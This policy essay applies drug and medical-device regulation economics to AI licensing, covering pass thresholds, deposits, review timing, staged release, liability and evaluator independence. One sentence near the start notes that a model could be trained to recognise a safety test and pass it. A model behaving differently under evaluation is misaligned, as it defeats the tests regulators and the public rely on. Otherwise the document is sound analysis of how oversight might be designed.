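In drug trials, cutting the false-pass rate from 2.5% to 0.5% takes about 40% more patients, which adds about $14 million to the cost of an average Phase III trial. To make the same cut, an AI evaluator only has to ask more questions. Suppose the regulator wants to pass a model that complies with 4% of dangerous requests and refuse one that complies with 6%. With about 2,200 requests, the better model would pass 95% of the time and the worse one 0.5% of the time. With about 2,700, the worse model's chance of passing would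 fall to 0.14%. These figures only cover the worse model passing by luck. A developer could also get it through by training it to recognise the test.

The rule also discourages retakes, because a gamble that loses money on average still does so when repeated. This works only if the developer pays in full for each attempt and learns nothing useful from failing. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the mark must be stricter when research costs the same however many claims a company tests. If a developer could enter ten versions of a model in one $5 million evaluation, the limit for each version would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%.

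Instead of tightening the pass mark, the regulator could make failure more expensive by requiring a newcomer to put down a deposit, returned only if its model passed. If 5% of unsafe models passed, a deposit of about $179 million would deter the developer of an unsafe model from applying. A developer whose model had a 95% chance of passing would lose about $9 million on average. But the newcomer would have to raise the whole deposit in advance, on top of the $2 billion it spent on the model.

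A deposit also helps with a weakness in the rule, which assumes that companies care only about expected profit. Managers of a firm with one product often gain personally from carrying on. If that gain is worth $10 million to them, a $5 million evaluation won't deter them, whatever the pass mark. Attitudes to risk matter too, as *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) discusses. A cautious company avoids gambles that would be profitable on average, which keeps out more bad products but can also keep out good ones.

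The rule also assumes the company knows whether its product is bad. Drug companies seldom know this, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. AI developers can test their own models cheaply before they apply, so they should know more than drug companies do about everyday failures, though not about rare disasters.

An approval threshold can also be too strict. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, extend the model to companies that also choose the size of their trials. Once the threshold is strict enough to deter companies from submitting any ineffective product, tightening it further only deters them from submitting effective products that would earn little. Using rough public figures, they find that the customary 5% suits a drug with about the median revenue, while a threshold between 10% and 20% would suit a cancer drug that would earn $5 billion. They also warn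 against judging a rule by the share of effective products it rejects. A looser threshold encourages companies to submit products that are only slightly better than existing ones, and many of these fail, so that share can rise even as more good products reach the market.

The regulator cannot set the pass mark by revenue alone, because a model that earns little can still do great harm. Deterrence alone would allow a much looser mark for a specialist firm that earns $20 million from an adapted model than for the example model, since a $5 million evaluation would deter the firm at any false-pass rate up to 25%.

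### Matching the mark to the harm

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) set the threshold for approval by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They used American data on the burden of 25 of the deadliest diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, they would accept a false-pass rate of 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they would accept only 1.2% to 1.5%.

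Bates and colleagues object that this calculation leaves out how companies would respond. At a 25% false-pass rate, a $50 million trial of a useless drug pays off on average whenever approval is worth more than $200 million. A looser standard for pancreatic cancer would therefore attract more useless drugs, which would invalidate the calculation. A regulator could avoid this by calculating both limits and using the stricter one.

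A patient dying of pancreatic cancer who takes a new drug bears its risk but also stands to gain from it, whereas the victims of an AI disaster may never have used the model. This is a reason to set a stricter standard for AI. Suppose that one submitted model in ten is unsafe, and that the test passes 90% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. A model that passes then has about a 0.6% chance of being unsafe. If releasing a safe model is worth $5 billion to society and releasing an unsafe one costs $100 billion, release makes sense when that chance is below about 4.8%, so the test is good enough. If an unsafe model would cost $1 trillion, the chance has to be below about 0.5%, so the test would have to pass no more than about 4% of unsafe models.

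The answer also depends on which models developers submit. If half of those models were unsafe, a model that passed would have about a 5% chance of being unsafe, which is too high even for the $100 billion disaster. Deterring developers from submitting unsafe models therefore makes every approval more reliable.

### How much testing to require

The best evidence on how much testing to require comes from Grennan and Town. They compared American and European rules for medical devices, using data from 2004 to 2013 on hospitals' purchases of heart stents, the small tubes that hold a blocked artery open.

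| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Arrival of a stent sold in both places | 10 months later | First |
| Stents with a published trial | 85% | 20% of those sold only in Europe |
| Average patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 for those sold only in Europe |

European doctors had more stents to choose from but knew less about them. Grennan and Town studied European hospitals' use of new stents, some of which were in American trials at the time. Use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, while use of the others did neither, although both groups had started with similar uncertainty. Doctors seem to have learned from the American trials, and Grennan and Town estimate that Europe's gain from stents would have been 6.4% smaller if the United States had tested as lightly as Europe did.

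Grennan and Town estimate that the best policy would have required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe did, and that Europe could have gained 3% to 7% by adopting it. These estimates rely on a simplified account of which firms would enter the market. They also cover only the value of testing whether a product works, whereas an AI licence would mostly concern safety. In an article for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town advise care in applying the results elsewhere.

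Their account of what makes a long trial worthwhile is easier to apply. The best trial length is shorter when trials are more expensive and longer when the products already on sale are better, because patients then lose less by waiting. By an industry estimate, a month of trials for a high-risk device costs about $1.6 million. A month's delay costs the developer of the example model $500 million if rivals don't wait. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, an extra month of testing must cut its probability by half a percentage point to justify that loss. If rivals wait too, a cut of 0.06 points is enough. Customers lose something in either case, but less if they already have a good older model.

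Since most AI evaluations take only days or weeks, the second month of a review will usually teach evaluators less than the first.

### Deadlines and fees

Since 1992 drug sponsors have paid fees to the FDA, which agreed in return to decide applications by set dates. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

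Faster reviews may have made some decisions worse. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They found that 14% of the first group and 3% of the second later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market for safety reasons. The FDA then found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records omitted others.

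A follow-up paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that approvals pile up just before deadlines. The link between these approvals and safety problems is less certain. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they saw as errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in that answer. But the corrected percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings make a large difference. Reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs would cause more safety problems whatever the deadline.

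An AI licence would need a deadline, and the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would give the developer a reason to answer questions slowly. If the regulator instead had to refuse and the developer had to apply again, a 20% chance of another one-month review would cost $100 million on average. Allowing the regulator one ten-day extension, with written reasons, would cost about $33 million at the same odds and relieve some of the last-minute pressure that Carpenter and colleagues describe.

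Fees are a cheap way to avoid delay. A $50 million fee equals about three days of the example model's sales and would pay for 100 evaluators at $500,000 each for a year. The drawback is that the regulator would depend on the companies that pay it. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, whereas six American developers signed the White House Accord. If those six funded an AI regulator equally, each would supply a sixth of the budget and could expect its complaints to carry weight. A multi-year budget fixed in law would reduce that influence.

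### Releasing in stages and withdrawing

Drug regulators often allow sales before they have all the evidence, as in accelerated approval. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 reached the market with one pivotal trial, and the FDA has paired its new one-trial default with a plan to collect more data after approval.

The stent study shows that such a plan needs records of use and outcomes. European doctors learned practically nothing from each other's use of new stents because nobody systematically recorded which patients received which stent and how they fared. Grennan and Town estimate that the gain from stents would rise by 15% to 18% if regulators could learn as much after approval as from trials, at no extra cost. That is an upper limit, because collecting data costs money and sponsors often neglect it once they have approval.

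Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) compare approval, withdrawal and liability as ways to govern products that firms test before release and keep learning about afterwards. The three belong together because, for example, the value of a review before release depends on how quickly the regulator can withdraw an unsafe product. Suppose one new model in 20 is unsafe and causes $4 billion of harm for each month on sale. If it stays on the market for ten months, the expected harm is $2 billion for each model released. A three-month review that caught every unsafe model would cost the developer of the example model $1.5 billion, so it would be worthwhile. If the regulator could detect the harm and withdraw the model within a month, the expected harm would be only $0.2 billion, and the review would cost much more than it saved.

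Withdrawing a model helps only when harm builds up gradually, as it would with bad medical advice or help with fraud. If a model enables one enormous attack, the attack does all its damage before anyone withdraws the model, so dangers of that kind need a check before release.

Withdrawal also works poorly once a developer has published a model's weights or someone has stolen them, because the regulator cannot recall the copies. A withdrawn drug runs out when its maker stops producing it, but people who have the weights can keep copying them, retraining them and sharing them under another name. A ban would bind law-abiding companies but do little to stop people who meant to misuse the model.

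In the calculation above, the expected harm from a published model would therefore be the full $2 billion, and probably more, because copies would stay in use after the ten months. The review would be worth its cost for a published model but not for one that the developer runs itself. A licence could treat publication as a separate stage, letting the developer sell access first and release the weights after some months without serious incidents. Developers who publish weights would object that this delays researchers and small firms that depend on published weights.

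Regulators can also limit how widely a company sells a new product. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies a regulator that sets this limit for a treatment, while the company wants the widest and quickest authorisation it can get. Bates and colleagues propose a version in which each licence caps what a company may earn. Stronger evidence raises the cap, but for a bad product the average cap cannot exceed what the company has paid for testing.

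Suppose a developer pays $5 million for an evaluation that a bad model passes 5% of the time. If its model passes, the developer may earn up to $100 million. It can then stake that licence and another $5 million on a harder evaluation, which a bad model passes 2% of the time. Passing raises the cap to $5.25 billion, more than the example model would earn in its lifetime. Failing cancels the licence. If the developer had already earned $40 million, it could stake only the remaining $60 million and the new $5 million, and passing would raise the cap to $3.25 billion.

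The FDA does not cap profits, and a regulator would struggle to work out how much a developer earned from one model among several. A limit on the number of customers would be easier to check, and would cost less than a complete ban on sales. If the developer of the example model could sell to a limited group that brought in 30% of normal income during a three-month review, the review would cost $1.05 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

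### Liability alongside a licence

Lawmakers would have to decide whether a licence protects a developer from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred most state lawsuits over medical devices that had won full FDA approval, but in 2009 it allowed them over approved drugs. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to keep looking for faults after it has a licence. Rogers found that injuries fell after device makers lost a legal defence, which supports leaving developers open to claims.

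Lawsuits can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s they led several companies to stop making vaccines for the United States. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Henry and colleagues argue for limiting liability on products such as vaccines, which benefit even people who never bought them. Some AI uses, such as finding software flaws so that others can fix them, may have similar benefits.

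Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a developer cannot lose more than it has. If a model has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $2 billion, but a developer with $5 billion to lose would bear only $100 million of it. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for American nuclear power stations, whose owners must buy cover and contribute to a shared fund after an accident. But insurers are unlikely to offer $100 billion of cover for a risk they cannot measure. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, provable harms than to disasters no developer could pay for, which are better handled by a check before release.

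Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation also relies on doctors, whom patients can sue for bad decisions. Most businesses that deploy an AI model have no comparable professional duty. A law that made only the developer liable would give those businesses less reason to use the model carefully.

### Who runs the tests

Drug sponsors run their own trials, but the FDA's statisticians receive the data on individual patients and can redo the analysis. The agency avoids the cost of the trials, but the sponsor controls their design.

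An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests would need the equivalent of patient data, a record of every run, including the questions, answers, settings and abandoned attempts. It could then repeat a sample of the tests. If a developer had falsified ten results out of 100 and the regulator repeated ten chosen at random, it would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

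Most current plans for AI rely on outside evaluators, including the auditors that companies in the White House Accord are due to hire. Manufacturers also pay the private bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had kept approving the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland said the company had deceived it. European rules at the time did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits.

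A field experiment in Gujarat, India, offers better evidence on payment. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

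Who chooses the evaluator could matter a lot for AI licensing. Suppose one of five evaluators wrongly passes 20% of unsafe models and the other four pass 2%. A developer that can choose will pick the lenient one. Random assignment would cut an unsafe model's chance of passing from 20% to 5.6%. For a newcomer with $3.5 billion of sales at stake, the expected gain from submitting an unsafe model would fall from $700 million to $196 million.

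The regulator could instead run every test itself. At $5 million each, testing 20 models a year would cost $100 million, about six days of the example model's sales. Hiring the staff would be harder than funding the tests, because the regulator would compete with AI companies for the same people. Government testers would also need access to unreleased models, which developers may be reluctant to give. A regulator with few experts could still assign the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and repeat part of their work.
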